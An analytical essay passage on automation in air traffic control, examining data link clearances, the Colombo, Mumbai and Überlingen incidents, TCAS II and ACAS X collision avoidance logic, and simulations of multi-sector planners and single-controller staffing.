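American crews can use data link to ask for a different altitude, a direct route to a point already on their flight plan, or a voice conversation. At centres with the newest services, they can also ask to deviate around weather. The controller sees each supported request and answers with a clearance, UNABLE or STANDBY.

The system also automatically rejects requests with added free text, requests sent where data link is not in use, and messages that combine two requests. According to the Data Communications Implementation Team, the system rejects combined requests because a controller might be able to approve only one of the two. If a request is still unanswered when the aircraft changes sector a second time, the system closes it and tells the crew to ask again.

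The ground system can therefore refuse a request but cannot grant one. A refusal leaves the aircraft on its existing clearance, which a controller has already approved, while a new clearance could take it into other traffic. The distinction is sensible, but staying on the existing clearance is not always safe. For example, a crew with a storm ahead who ask to fly around it automatically receive UNABLE if the centre lacks the newest services.

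Over land, pilots can repeat the request by radio within seconds, but over an ocean this can take longer. The FAA's *Section 3. Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)* makes data link, where available, the primary means of communication beyond the range of ordinary VHF radio, with long-range radio, satellite voice or a third party as a backup. The FAA's *ATS Data Link Services in NAT Airspace* (2004) warned crews that the ground system at Shanwick, which controls much of the eastern North Atlantic, would reject some emergency messages during the first two phases of trials. A crew who noticed the rejection could try another channel, but they would lose time in an emergency.

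Pilots over the ocean often ask to change level, because airliners can fly higher as they burn fuel. Before granting a request, a controller can run a probe, which checks the requested climb for conflicts. A ground system could in principle approve the climb automatically whenever the probe found no conflict. Neither the American domestic system nor the oceanic sector at Colombo in Sri Lanka does this, though other oceanic centres may.

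The controller who grants the climb can use information the probe may lack. For example, they may have just allowed a nearby aircraft to leave its planned route to avoid a storm. Their approval also matters more over an ocean than under radar, because a controller who receives only periodic position reports may not see a mistaken climb until it is over.

### Colombo, Mumbai and Gander

On 6 May 2022, two Qatar Airways Boeing 777s were flying the same route near Colombo, one at flight level 300 and the other behind it at 320. The crew of the lower aircraft asked by CPDLC to climb to 340. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Final Report* (2022) gives the required spacing as 50 nautical miles and shows the two aircraft 8.9 miles apart. One controller approved the climb and a second sent the clearance.

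The second controller had run a probe, and the system displayed a conflict warning 12 seconds before the clearance went out. Neither controller noticed the warning, and the system did not block the clearance. The controllers had no clear division of responsibilities. They were in the eighteenth hour of a 24-hour shift, although both had had rest periods.

The controller realised the mistake and, ten seconds after sending the clearance, began a message telling the crew to disregard it. The crew did not accept the climb for another 30 seconds, so the correction might have arrived in time. But she had selected the wrong aircraft, and the correction and two further messages went to the flight at 320. She discovered this about two and a half minutes after the first correction and requested a position report, which showed that the other aircraft had already reached 340.

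Two controllers handled the request, and both missed the conflict. A system that refused to send a clearance while a conflict warning was active would have stopped the error. This doesn't show that automatic approval would be safer overall, because investigators examine the dangerous clearances that controllers let through, and there is no matching count of those they stopped. The incident does support making the computer's warning harder to miss, as Maastricht's level menu does by highlighting unsafe choices.

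In the second incident, on 14 September 2022, a Virgin Atlantic Boeing 787-9 was approaching Mumbai at flight level 410, 2,000 feet above an Air India 787-8 that was ahead on the same airway. One of the two pilots on duty had left the flight deck. The other made an approved speed increase but also began descending to flight level 340 without a controller's clearance. According to SKYbrary's *B789 / B788, en-route, northwest of Mumbai India, 2022* (2024), Indian investigators concluded that the crew had been expecting a descent and had possibly mistaken a broken radio call for permission.

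Both controllers saw the aircraft descend. One used CPDLC to tell the crew to maintain flight level 400, and they acknowledged, but the aircraft descended for another ten seconds and reached flight level 389. It passed through the Air India flight's level with 3 miles between them, and again as it climbed back. The onboard collision avoidance systems did not issue a resolution advisory.

Controller validation could not have prevented this descent, because there was no clearance to review. Waiting for written confirmation over CPDLC, the primary means of communication in that airspace, might have kept the pilot from descending. An altitude report might also have exposed the misunderstanding, but only if the crew had sent it before starting down.

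The recovery also included a data link error. The controller of the next sector could not reach the crew by radio and asked a colleague to send them the frequency by CPDLC. The colleague typed the wrong frequency, and the crew called on it and needed a correction before they reached the right controller. Another aircraft was close by at the time. A message prepared by the computer, as in the American system, would probably have contained the right frequency.

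Route changes over the North Atlantic have caused a less dramatic but more frequent problem. In December 2024 the Canadian oceanic centre at Gander began sending amended routes by CPDLC, according to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff. About five minutes after a crew replied WILCO, Gander asked them to confirm their assigned route. Some crews answered before they had loaded the whole new route, so their aircraft sent back the old one, according to an FAA notice to operators.

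Gander's system compares the reported route with the clearance and alerts a controller when they differ. It caught cases where crews had received the right clearance but had not yet entered it. Approving the route a second time would not have prevented these errors. Resolving the alerts took controllers' time and could distract them from more important work. Gander went back to voice for reroutes in May 2025. Shieff (2026), in *Gander's Bringing Back CPDLC Oceanic Reroutes*, reports that text messages would return for eastbound flights on 2 July 2026.

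### Whether mild errors explain the missing check

The idea that messages go unchecked because their errors are mild fits the connection messages and most automatic refusals, but it fits frequency changes less well. A wrong frequency is usually a minor nuisance, because the crew call, hear nothing and go back to the previous one. Yet an American controller still has to send every transfer. This seems to be more because the controller decides when to hand off the aircraft than because a wrong frequency is dangerous.

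Altimeter settings fit even less well, because the system attaches them without separate approval and a large error could be serious. Near the ground, one inch of mercury corresponds to about 1,000 feet. If the correct setting is 29.12 inches and the message contains 30.12, a crew who use it will fly about 1,000 feet too low, which equals the vertical separation minimum.

Whether anyone notices the error depends on where it arose. Transponders report height against a standard pressure, and the ground system corrects it for local pressure before displaying it. If only the pressure in the message is wrong, the controller sees the aircraft 1,000 feet below its assigned altitude. If the ground system uses the same wrong pressure, the aircraft appears to be at its assigned altitude. Other aircraft with the same setting would be too low by the same amount, so they would stay separated from one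 another, but not necessarily from high ground or from an aircraft using the correct pressure.

A sudden one-inch change in the setting would look odd to most crews, who can check it against airport weather broadcasts. The Data Communications Implementation Team tells crews not to use the data link setting for final approach when a normal source is available, which limits the risk where the aircraft is closest to the ground. An error of a tenth of an inch is harder to spot, but it moves the aircraft by only about 100 feet.

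A better explanation for the missing check is that a controller could add very little to it. The system copies a measurement, and a controller asked to approve it would probably look at the same stored value. In the earlier model, *d*, the chance of catching an error, would be close to zero, while checking every setting would still take time. The same reasoning does not extend to a climb clearance, because the controller may well know something that the computer does not. Years of reliable altimeter messages would therefore be weak evidence that a program could also choose the altitude safely.

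## Collision avoidance instructions that bypass the controller

Airliners already carry a computer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), that chooses between a climb and a descent without a controller's approval. As a last barrier against collision, it issues the resolution advisories described earlier, which pilots must follow even when the controller has told them to do something else. Supporters of automation can therefore cite TCAS II as a case where a machine's instruction reaches pilots unchecked and overrides the controller's. How much this supports unchecked clearances depends on why aviation made the exception.

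### From interrogation to advisory

TCAS II sends a radio signal, called an interrogation, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and the reply contains the aircraft's height. Direction is harder to measure. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), conventional equipment cannot track aircraft horizontally well enough to recommend turns, so TCAS II advises only on climbing and descending.

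The computer then estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest. In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, proposed dividing the distance between them by the speed at which it is shrinking:

τ = distance / closing speed

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so τ falls to 35 seconds when they are 9.3 miles apart. A pair closing at 4 miles a minute reaches 35 seconds at 2.3 miles. A threshold in seconds therefore gives both pairs the same warning time, unlike a threshold in miles.

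The time threshold for a resolution advisory is 15 seconds near the ground and rises to 35 seconds at high levels. Aircraft closer than a set distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 miles, also qualify, because the calculated time to the closest point can stay long when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. A second test applies the same idea to height, and the FAA gives its limit as 600 to 800 feet. Two aircraft in level flight 1,000 feet apart vertically therefore do not set off an advisory. Pilots usually get a traffic advisory first, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre.

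If both tests are met, TCAS II projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance at the closest point. It then picks the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a climbing aircraft that needs 400 feet of vertical distance. Slowing or stopping the climb would not achieve this, but descending at either 1,500 or 2,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS II advises descending at 1,500.

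When both aircraft carry the equipment, their computers must not select the same direction. Every transponder has a unique address, and the computer on the aircraft with the lower address selects first. It sends the other computer a short message that rules out either climbing or descending, and that computer selects from the remaining options. Both computers reassess the encounter every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse their advice.

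### Why approval would take too long

Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot should react within five seconds and pull up at a quarter of *g*, reaching the required rate about three seconds later. With 35 seconds' warning, the aircraft gains about 710 feet before the closest point. If a controller's approval added ten seconds, it would gain about 460 feet. Near the ground, where the warning is 15 seconds, the same delay would reduce the gain from about 210 feet to zero.

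Ten seconds is optimistic, because each crew would have to report its advisory, and the controller would have to look at both aircraft and answer each crew on a frequency that carries one voice at a time. If a report and an answer took four seconds each and the controller needed five seconds to think, the first crew would wait 13 seconds and the second would wait 26. With five seconds to react, the second pilot would begin to move the aircraft four seconds before the closest point. By then the computers might have changed their advisories. Data link would be worse, since a single exchange can take longer than the whole encounter.

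The traffic advisory would not provide a useful head start, because it contains no manoeuvre to approve.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening, a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev 154 from Moscow to Barcelona were converging at flight level 360 near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The second controller on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice the company had tolerated for years. The sequence below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Times are in UTC.

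| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 350, a transmission of almost eight seconds |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS II announces "descend" in the Boeing and "climb" in the Tupolev, whose pilot begins to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing pilot begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory, and the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
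| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's advisory strengthens to "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's advisory strengthens to "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller did not know about the advisories when he repeated his instruction. The Boeing crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it and 13 seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, although their display showed it to the left.

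The collision happened about 1,100 feet below both aircraft's cruising level. If the Boeing had stayed at flight level 360, it would have passed roughly that far above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed as its collision avoidance system advised, the distance would have been larger still. Either the controller's plan or the collision avoidance systems' plan could have prevented the collision, but each crew followed a different one, so both aircraft descended.

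The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the prescribed separation, and the Tupolev crew descended against their TCAS advisory. The BFU also listed deeper causes, including incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS and the company's failure to keep its night workstations continuously staffed.

The software also had a flaw. Version 7.0 of TCAS II, which both aircraft carried, could reverse an advisory, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. This could happen when one crew obeyed the advisory and the other obeyed a controller's instruction to move in the same direction. Version 7.1 fixed the flaw by allowing a reversal for the complying crew if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew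 would presumably have received a late instruction to climb.

The same danger had already led to a near collision in Japan on 31 January 2001. Near Yaizu, a Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their advisory to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their advisory to descend. The crews saw each other and swerved at the last moment. The manoeuvres injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

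The investigators concluded that the only acceptable procedure was to follow the advisory. Consulting the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the collision, and the BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and comply. European rules now require compliance. Under the UK version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

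Pilots may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take precedence. While the crew are following an advisory that departs from their clearance, the controller is no longer responsible for separating the aircraft involved. The rule therefore transfers both the decision and the responsibility to another system, which is different from simply leaving out the controller's approval.

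### Measuring whether the advice helps

Engineers express the benefit as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

A ratio of 0 per cent would mean the system removed all the risk, and 100 per cent would mean it made no difference. The numerator has to include both the collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of one it has not detected. In simulations, engineers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

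Real near collisions are too rare to test the software on, so researchers generate artificial ones from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. For one set of American models, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks. They fitted one network of probabilities to the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another to the changes from each moment to the next. Sampling from both networks produces new encounters that resemble the recorded ones. Researchers simulate each encounter with and without TCAS II and compare the results.

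If near collisions occur once in a billion samples, estimating their risk by simulation takes billions of runs. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it generates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each one a smaller weight in the result. The estimate still depends on the accuracy of the model, the limitation of simulation described earlier.

Estimates of how much TCAS II reduces the risk of a near collision vary with the model and its assumptions. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the system's successor, cite an estimate that it cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. These factors correspond to risk ratios of 12.5 and 1.6 per cent. A European study estimated a ratio of 4.9 per cent for version 7.1, so for every 1,000 near collisions without the system, about 49 would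 remain or arise with it. That figure covers only the decision logic and excludes failures to detect the other aircraft.

Pilots, however, fly 40 to 50 per cent of advisories incorrectly, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which cites EUROCONTROL figures from 2022. These errors are not always dangerous, since a pilot can climb too slowly and still clear the other aircraft. But EUROCONTROL calls the pilot's response the most important single factor in the system's performance and warns that an incorrect response can create more risk than having no equipment.

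If one crew ignores its advisory in a quarter of encounters, and protection then falls to the level for one equipped aircraft (it may fall further), the overall risk ratio is roughly 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 12.5, or about 4.3 per cent. Encounters with a non-compliant crew account for nearly three-quarters of that remaining risk. Airbus has responded with a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. By September 2021, about a third of its A330s and A320-family aircraft were using it.

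Some pilots may hesitate because many advisories turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose one aircraft is climbing to level 340 while another above it is descending to level 350. TCAS II detects that they are converging but has no data on the levels their crews have selected, so it may issue an advisory even though both would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories begin while the aircraft still have their normal separation. The controller may well know that such an advisory is unnecessary, but the crew cannot confirm this in time and must follow it anyway. This usually results in a short deviation and some extra work for the controller.

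### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS II contains many hand-written rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. In 2009 the FAA began funding a replacement, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table computed in advance. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners.

Each entry describes a situation by the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. For every available advisory, the table gives an expected cost. A collision costs a great deal, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory costs a little. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

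*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *J* is the expected cost of advisory *a* in situation *s*, and *c* is its immediate cost. *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and "min" selects the available advisory with the lowest expected cost in *s*′. The sum covers all possible next situations. The probabilities account for pilots who respond slowly and for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed.

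In flight, the exact situation is uncertain, so the system averages each action's penalties over the possible situations, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly below. With invented penalties of 10 and 60 for a descent in those two cases, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. If a climb has penalties of 70 and 8, its average is about 51. Doing nothing has a penalty of 30 in both cases, so the system advises a descent. When the two aircraft are at almost the same height and there is still time, waiting until it is clearer which one will end up higher can have the lowest average penalty.

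The developers spent 15 months alternately simulating and adjusting the system. They also flew 279 scripted encounters, followed by nine months of ordinary flights across the United States, which revealed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software needed changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a learning program that searches for the most likely ways to make a prototype fail. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show that none remain.

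Mathematicians have tried to provide stronger guarantees. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), an earlier analysis of a similar design had limited value because it divided continuous motion into steps and assumed that the other aircraft moved at random. At Überlingen, one aircraft's motion was not random, because its pilots were following a controller's instruction.

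In the European validation study, ACAS Xa had a risk ratio of 3.7 to 4.2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for TCAS II. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 advisories and TCAS II issued 1,624. The improvement was largest, at about 47 per cent, when one pilot did not comply. But TCAS II gave more protection between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment.

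Approval of ACAS X has come faster than its installation. The American standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* took effect in November 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* opened European airspace to ACAS Xa in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there, because some components lacked approval and manufacturers' plans were uncertain. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, so it probably still produces nearly all advisories in 2026.

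After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, American lawmakers agreed in principle to require more aircraft to carry receivers for other aircraft's position broadcasts (Noëth, 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*). ACAS Xa uses such broadcasts, but a receiver alone does not give pilots resolution advisories.

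### Whether the precedent covers routine clearances

Supporters of unchecked clearances can draw a good argument from this history. Regulators accepted a collision avoidance system that sometimes gives unnecessary advice and can occasionally cause a collision, because the evidence, much of it from simulation, showed that following it was safer than the alternatives. At Yaizu and Überlingen, controllers' instructions undid a solution that two computers had already coordinated. If human involvement can make a good machine instruction less safe, a rule that always requires approval also needs evidence.

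The main argument against extending the precedent is that TCAS II steps in when two aircraft seem about to collide, so a system that leaves 5 per cent of the risk is a large improvement, whereas an aircraft waiting for a routine clearance is normally in no danger. If a program wrongly clears IVB995 through the level of DJK0905, it creates a new conflict. A fair risk ratio for that program would compare it with controllers who approve each message, and they already keep the risk very low.

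An error rate that is tolerable for a rare emergency manoeuvre could be far too high for clearances, which pilots receive much more often. In the European simulation, TCAS II issued about one advisory per 7,400 flight hours. If a flight receives four clearances an hour, there are roughly 30,000 clearances for every advisory.

Issuing routine clearances is also a broader task than avoiding an imminent collision. TCAS II usually deals with one other aircraft, chooses from a short list of vertical manoeuvres and finishes in under a minute. A routine clearance may have to remain safe for 20 minutes, fit the next sector's plans and allow for an approaching storm. TCAS II also adds a safeguard to the controller's work that is independent of the ground system, whereas sending clearances without a controller's check removes a safeguard.

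On balance, the precedent supports skipping controller approval when the danger leaves no time for it. That could include some urgent instructions from a ground computer, such as a turn to resolve a conflict two minutes away while the controller is busy with another aircraft. The precedent gives little support for sending IVB995's climb clearance without approval, because the climb can wait.

The priority rule does not transfer directly to routine clearances either. Pilots must follow an advisory over the controller's instruction because the controller may not know about the advisory and has no time to improve on it. With a routine clearance there is usually time to correct a mistake, so the controller's spoken instruction should normally override the program's message. For that to work, the controller has to see each message as soon as it goes out. Otherwise they could give one aircraft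 an instruction without knowing that the program has just moved another into its path, much as the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend without knowing that the Boeing was descending too.

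## Route changes proposed from outside the sector and the local controller's approval

A route change often begins outside the sector where it takes effect. Planners who watch a whole region can see a storm 300 miles ahead, or too many flights heading for one airport, sooner than a controller busy with the next few minutes. A computer can help them by comparing many alternative routes. But regional planners may not be watching the traffic around the aircraft. In sector validation, the controllers responsible for the aircraft check the proposal against that traffic before the crew receive it. They also learn about the change, which they might not if somebody elsewhere approved it, so their next instruction is less likely to contradict it.

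### What the sector controller knows

When the executive controller turns an aircraft by radio, at first only the controller and the crew may know. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) describes a NASA simulation in which controllers could give an aircraft a new heading and leave its route in the computer unchanged until it was back on course. One controller said this added a little work because he had to remember which aircraft he had turned. Until he updated the route, a planner's computer would have predicted the wrong path.

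Controllers also forget to enter clearances or enter them wrongly, as happened in the speech recognition trial described earlier. A program that relies on those entries would have some wrong information about what aircraft are going to do.

Agreements between sectors can be equally hard to see from outside. The planner controller may have telephoned the next sector and agreed to hand over IVB995 at flight level 360 instead of the usual 380, because another aircraft is climbing through 380 near the boundary. Near storms, the executive may have allowed a crew to fly up to 20 miles left of their route and choose their own way between the clouds. Nobody can predict the aircraft's exact path, but the executive knows to keep other aircraft away from that side. A crew may also have said that they are too heavy to climb for another half hour, or that a passenger is ill and they may have to divert.

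Better software could record more of this information, which would weaken the case for sector validation. But someone has to enter it, and controllers have the least time to do so when traffic is heavy and their plans are changing fastest.

The sector controller lacks information too. They may not know that a storm will block the route in 45 minutes, so a useful detour can look pointless to them.

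### Two clearances for one aircraft

Suppose a planning program outside the sector may send clearances without the sector's approval. IVB995 and DJK0905 are both cruising at flight level 360, and their paths will cross at 10:04. The sector's executive controller and the program both detect the conflict. The controller decides to move IVB995 down 2,000 feet, but the program calculates that it should climb 2,000 feet.

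| Time | Event | Level of IVB995 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The executive clears IVB995 by radio to descend to 340, and the crew start down at 1,000 feet a minute | 360 |
| 10:00:10 | The program, which has no record of the radio clearance, sends "climb to 380" by data link | Just below 360 |
| 10:02:00 | The crew level off, read the message, assume the controller has changed the plan, reply WILCO and start to climb at 1,000 feet a minute | 340 |
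| 10:03:00 | IVB995 is 1,000 feet below DJK0905 and still climbing | 350 |
| 10:04:00 | Both aircraft reach the crossing point | 360 |

If the crew had followed only the executive, IVB995 would have crossed at 340. If they had followed only the program, it would have crossed at 380, even if they had waited until 10:02 to climb. Either plan would have worked, but following one and then the other puts both aircraft at the same place and height. Similarly, at Überlingen two workable plans became dangerous when combined.

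The rule allowing only one open data link exchange about an aircraft's vertical path would not have stopped the second clearance, because the executive gave the first by radio. A careful crew would ask which clearance to follow, and the executive might notice the climb soon after 10:02. With sector validation, the executive would see a proposal to climb an aircraft they had just told to descend, and would reject it. If the program only notified the executive when it sent the message, the executive would still have almost two minutes to cancel it by radio before the crew acted.

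Human controllers can also contradict one another in this way. *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* describes an aircraft in radio contact with one sector while its data link is still connected to another, so each sector can send it a different clearance. Within one sector, the planner may send a message to help a busy executive controller who has already chosen another solution. The article recommends that planners coordinate with the executive before sending a message or, if that is not practical, tell the executive immediately afterwards. Providers can also forbid controllers to use data link before a crew has called the new sector, or once a transfer has begun.

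Coordination takes time, and a safe clearance can become unsafe while it waits. In an example from the same article, ZGV123 has to descend from flight level 350 to pass below another aircraft. The controller sends the clearance four minutes before the two will be 8 miles apart. That allows one minute for the aircraft to establish its descent and three minutes to reach flight level 290 at 2,000 feet a minute. If the crew take two minutes to respond, only one minute remains for the 6,000-foot descent, and an airliner can't descend that fast. A two-minute wait for approval would have the same effect. The clearance would be safe if the controller sent it six minutes ahead.

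### The multi-sector planner

Such delays matter much less for changes planned half an hour ahead. Researchers in Europe and the United States have therefore studied a multi-sector planner, who adjusts individual flights' routes across several sectors to avoid storms or spread out traffic.

In *Study of an ATC Baseline for the Evaluation of Team Configurations*, Willems, Heiney and Sollenberger (2005) tested an early version of this approach at the FAA, without new planning software. Thirty controllers worked in teams of three. In one arrangement, each controller had a sector. In another, two controllers worked sectors and the third helped both as an airspace coordinator, proposing changes through the sector controllers.

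The researchers also asked about a planner who would instruct aircraft directly. The controllers preferred the coordinator, whom they expected to be more helpful and to interfere less with their own plans. They had not tried working with the planner, but they had experienced someone else changing the traffic in their sectors.

Sector controllers reported more work when the team included a coordinator, but this is hard to interpret because two of them were then covering airspace that three had shared. Controllers working as coordinators reported putting less effort into looking for conflicts, and more into looking for direct routes, than when they worked a sector. A planner who is mainly trying to shorten routes may therefore be a weaker check on separation, even with the same training as the sector controller.

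NASA and the FAA ran a larger simulation in 2009, with planning software and data link on every aircraft. *A Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Multi-Sector Planning Operations* (Smith, Lee and colleagues) compared two ways of staffing it. In one, the existing traffic manager and area supervisor planned the route changes, and in the other, four multi-sector planners joined them. Seven sectors of the Kansas City centre handled eight traffic scenarios under each arrangement, four with storms and four with 1.5 times the then-current traffic.

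Whether the sector controller had to approve a route change depended on when it would take effect. If the change was due within 30 minutes, the planner sent the proposed route to the sector controller, who reviewed it and sent it to the aircraft if it was acceptable. If the change was more than 30 minutes away, planners and traffic managers could send the clearance straight to the crew.

An airliner flying 8 nautical miles a minute covers 240 in half an hour, so a change that far ahead usually begins in another sector. It should not affect the present controller's traffic, and controllers along the new route have time to prepare for it. But the rule works only if the crew waits until the right moment to turn. *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* warns that pilots can misread a clearance to a point via a specified route as permission to fly straight to that point. The aircraft would then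 turn immediately, in a sector whose controller had never seen the message. The new route may also no longer connect to the aircraft's path if the controller has just given the crew a shortcut past the point where it starts.

| Measure in the 2009 simulation | Without extra planners | With four planners |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' workload, from 1 to 6 | 3.09 | 2.82 |
| Predicted conflicts per run, heavy traffic | 119 | 103 |
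| Predicted conflicts per run, storms | 68 | 57 |
| Aircraft that entered storms despite a new route | 81 of 298 | 51 of 289 |

The reductions in workload and storm encounters were statistically significant, but the reductions in conflicts were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The conflicts counted were software predictions, typically for the next 12 minutes, which controllers could still resolve. Flights did not become significantly shorter. The planners also made coordination more complicated, and calls between the planning staff rose from about 35 to 92 per run.

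None of this shows that removing the sector's approval made the work safer or easier, because the 30-minute rule applied under both arrangements. Adding four people probably explains much of the improvement. The storm results also do not show how the unchecked clearances performed, because Smith and colleagues counted them together with planners' proposals that went through a controller.

The controllers cared more about the quality of a route than about who had designed it. They were willing to carry out a planner's proposals if the routes looked credible and they trusted the planner. They also wanted to know the reason for a change, and thought a single word such as "traffic" or an abbreviation for weather might be enough. If they knew the reason, they could adjust the route slightly to suit their own traffic and still achieve its purpose. Being able only to accept or reject a proposal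 would make that harder.

In a 2010 follow-up, controllers in four sectors rejected ten of the 229 electronic requests they received over eight one-hour runs. They carried out 218 and left one unanswered, seconds before a run ended. Each sector had a radar controller and an associate, and the study let supervisors and traffic managers do the planning. Most requests came from other controllers, often from the associate in the same sector. Traffic managers and supervisors sent 63, of which the controllers rejected only one.

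Nine of the ten rejected requests came from the sector's own associate, who cancelled five of them. Smith and colleagues give mostly routine reasons for the rejections, such as a problem having disappeared or somebody having found a better route. In the neighbouring airspace, which retired controllers ran for the researchers, nobody rejected any of the 1,366 requests.

This might mean that the planners' routes were good, or that controllers approved them without looking closely, a problem that experiments have studied directly. Researchers would have to know which proposals were bad to tell the two apart.

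Approval of route changes did not prevent every loss of separation. The 2010 simulation had 20, and 17 of them involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending. The researchers found no link between these losses and multi-sector planning. Two sectors with especially difficult traffic, both worked by retired controllers, also accounted for 17 of the 20.

In the debriefing, participants discussed a policy of moving aircraft without data link before equipped ones, to reward airlines that had installed it. A traffic manager expected "severe resistance" if controllers were told which aircraft to turn. Another thought planners could apply the policy well ahead of a conflict, but the controller had to decide once it was close. This division fits the 30-minute rule fairly well, although neither simulation tested whether 30 minutes was better than other limits, such as 20 or 45.

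### One controller in place of two

Each sector in the 2010 simulation had a second controller who could question a proposal. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one controller with additional software could do the work of two. The German Aerospace Center ran the trial in autumn 2023 with seven controllers from Germany and Austria, who worked a simulated Maastricht sector over north-western Germany.

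The trial combined two staffing levels with two traffic levels (a 2 × 2 design). The same people worked under the different conditions (a within-subjects design), which reduces the effect of differences in skill. Traffic was at 40 or 80 per cent of declared capacity, the most aircraft the sector may accept in a given period. Each pair worked the low-traffic two-person run only once, so the four conditions did not have equal numbers of runs.

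When working alone, the controllers had six tools. One highlighted aircraft that would come into conflict within five minutes. Another automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if it found no conflict, a small approval task that a planner normally does. The software did not send clearances to aircraft. The controllers could also send common instructions to every aircraft by data link, with replies about as fast as by voice.

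| Staffing | Traffic | Runs | Losses of separation | Wrong exit levels per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | 40% | 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| One controller with tools | 40% | 7 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Two controllers | 80% | 7 | 6 | 10.0 |
| One controller with tools | 80% | 7 | 0 | 9.3 |

A wrong exit level means an aircraft left the sector more than 200 feet from the level agreed with the next sector. The averages in that column leave out three runs in which the coordination system failed. The numbers are much higher than in real operations, partly because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected.

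The separation results look impressive, but the trial removed the second controller, added the tools and moved most instructions from radio to data link all at once. At the higher traffic level, controllers in the two-person team spent 22 per cent of the run transmitting by radio, compared with 2 per cent for those working alone. Hunger and colleagues think the conflict highlighting in particular may have prevented losses of separation. To find out what the second person contributed, they would also need runs in which two controllers had the same tools and data link.

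The highlighting did not cover exit levels, and in light traffic the single controllers made more exit-level errors per run than the pairs. The researchers suggest that a planner could have caught some of these, since agreeing exit levels is a planner's main task. In heavier traffic the single controllers did slightly better, and neither difference was statistically significant. It is reasonable to expect software to replace a second person's check only for the errors it looks for, but this trial is too small to confirm this.

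Fourteen runs without a loss of separation are also too few to show that losses are rare. By the calculation used earlier for flights without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit may be higher still, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent and the same seven people worked them.

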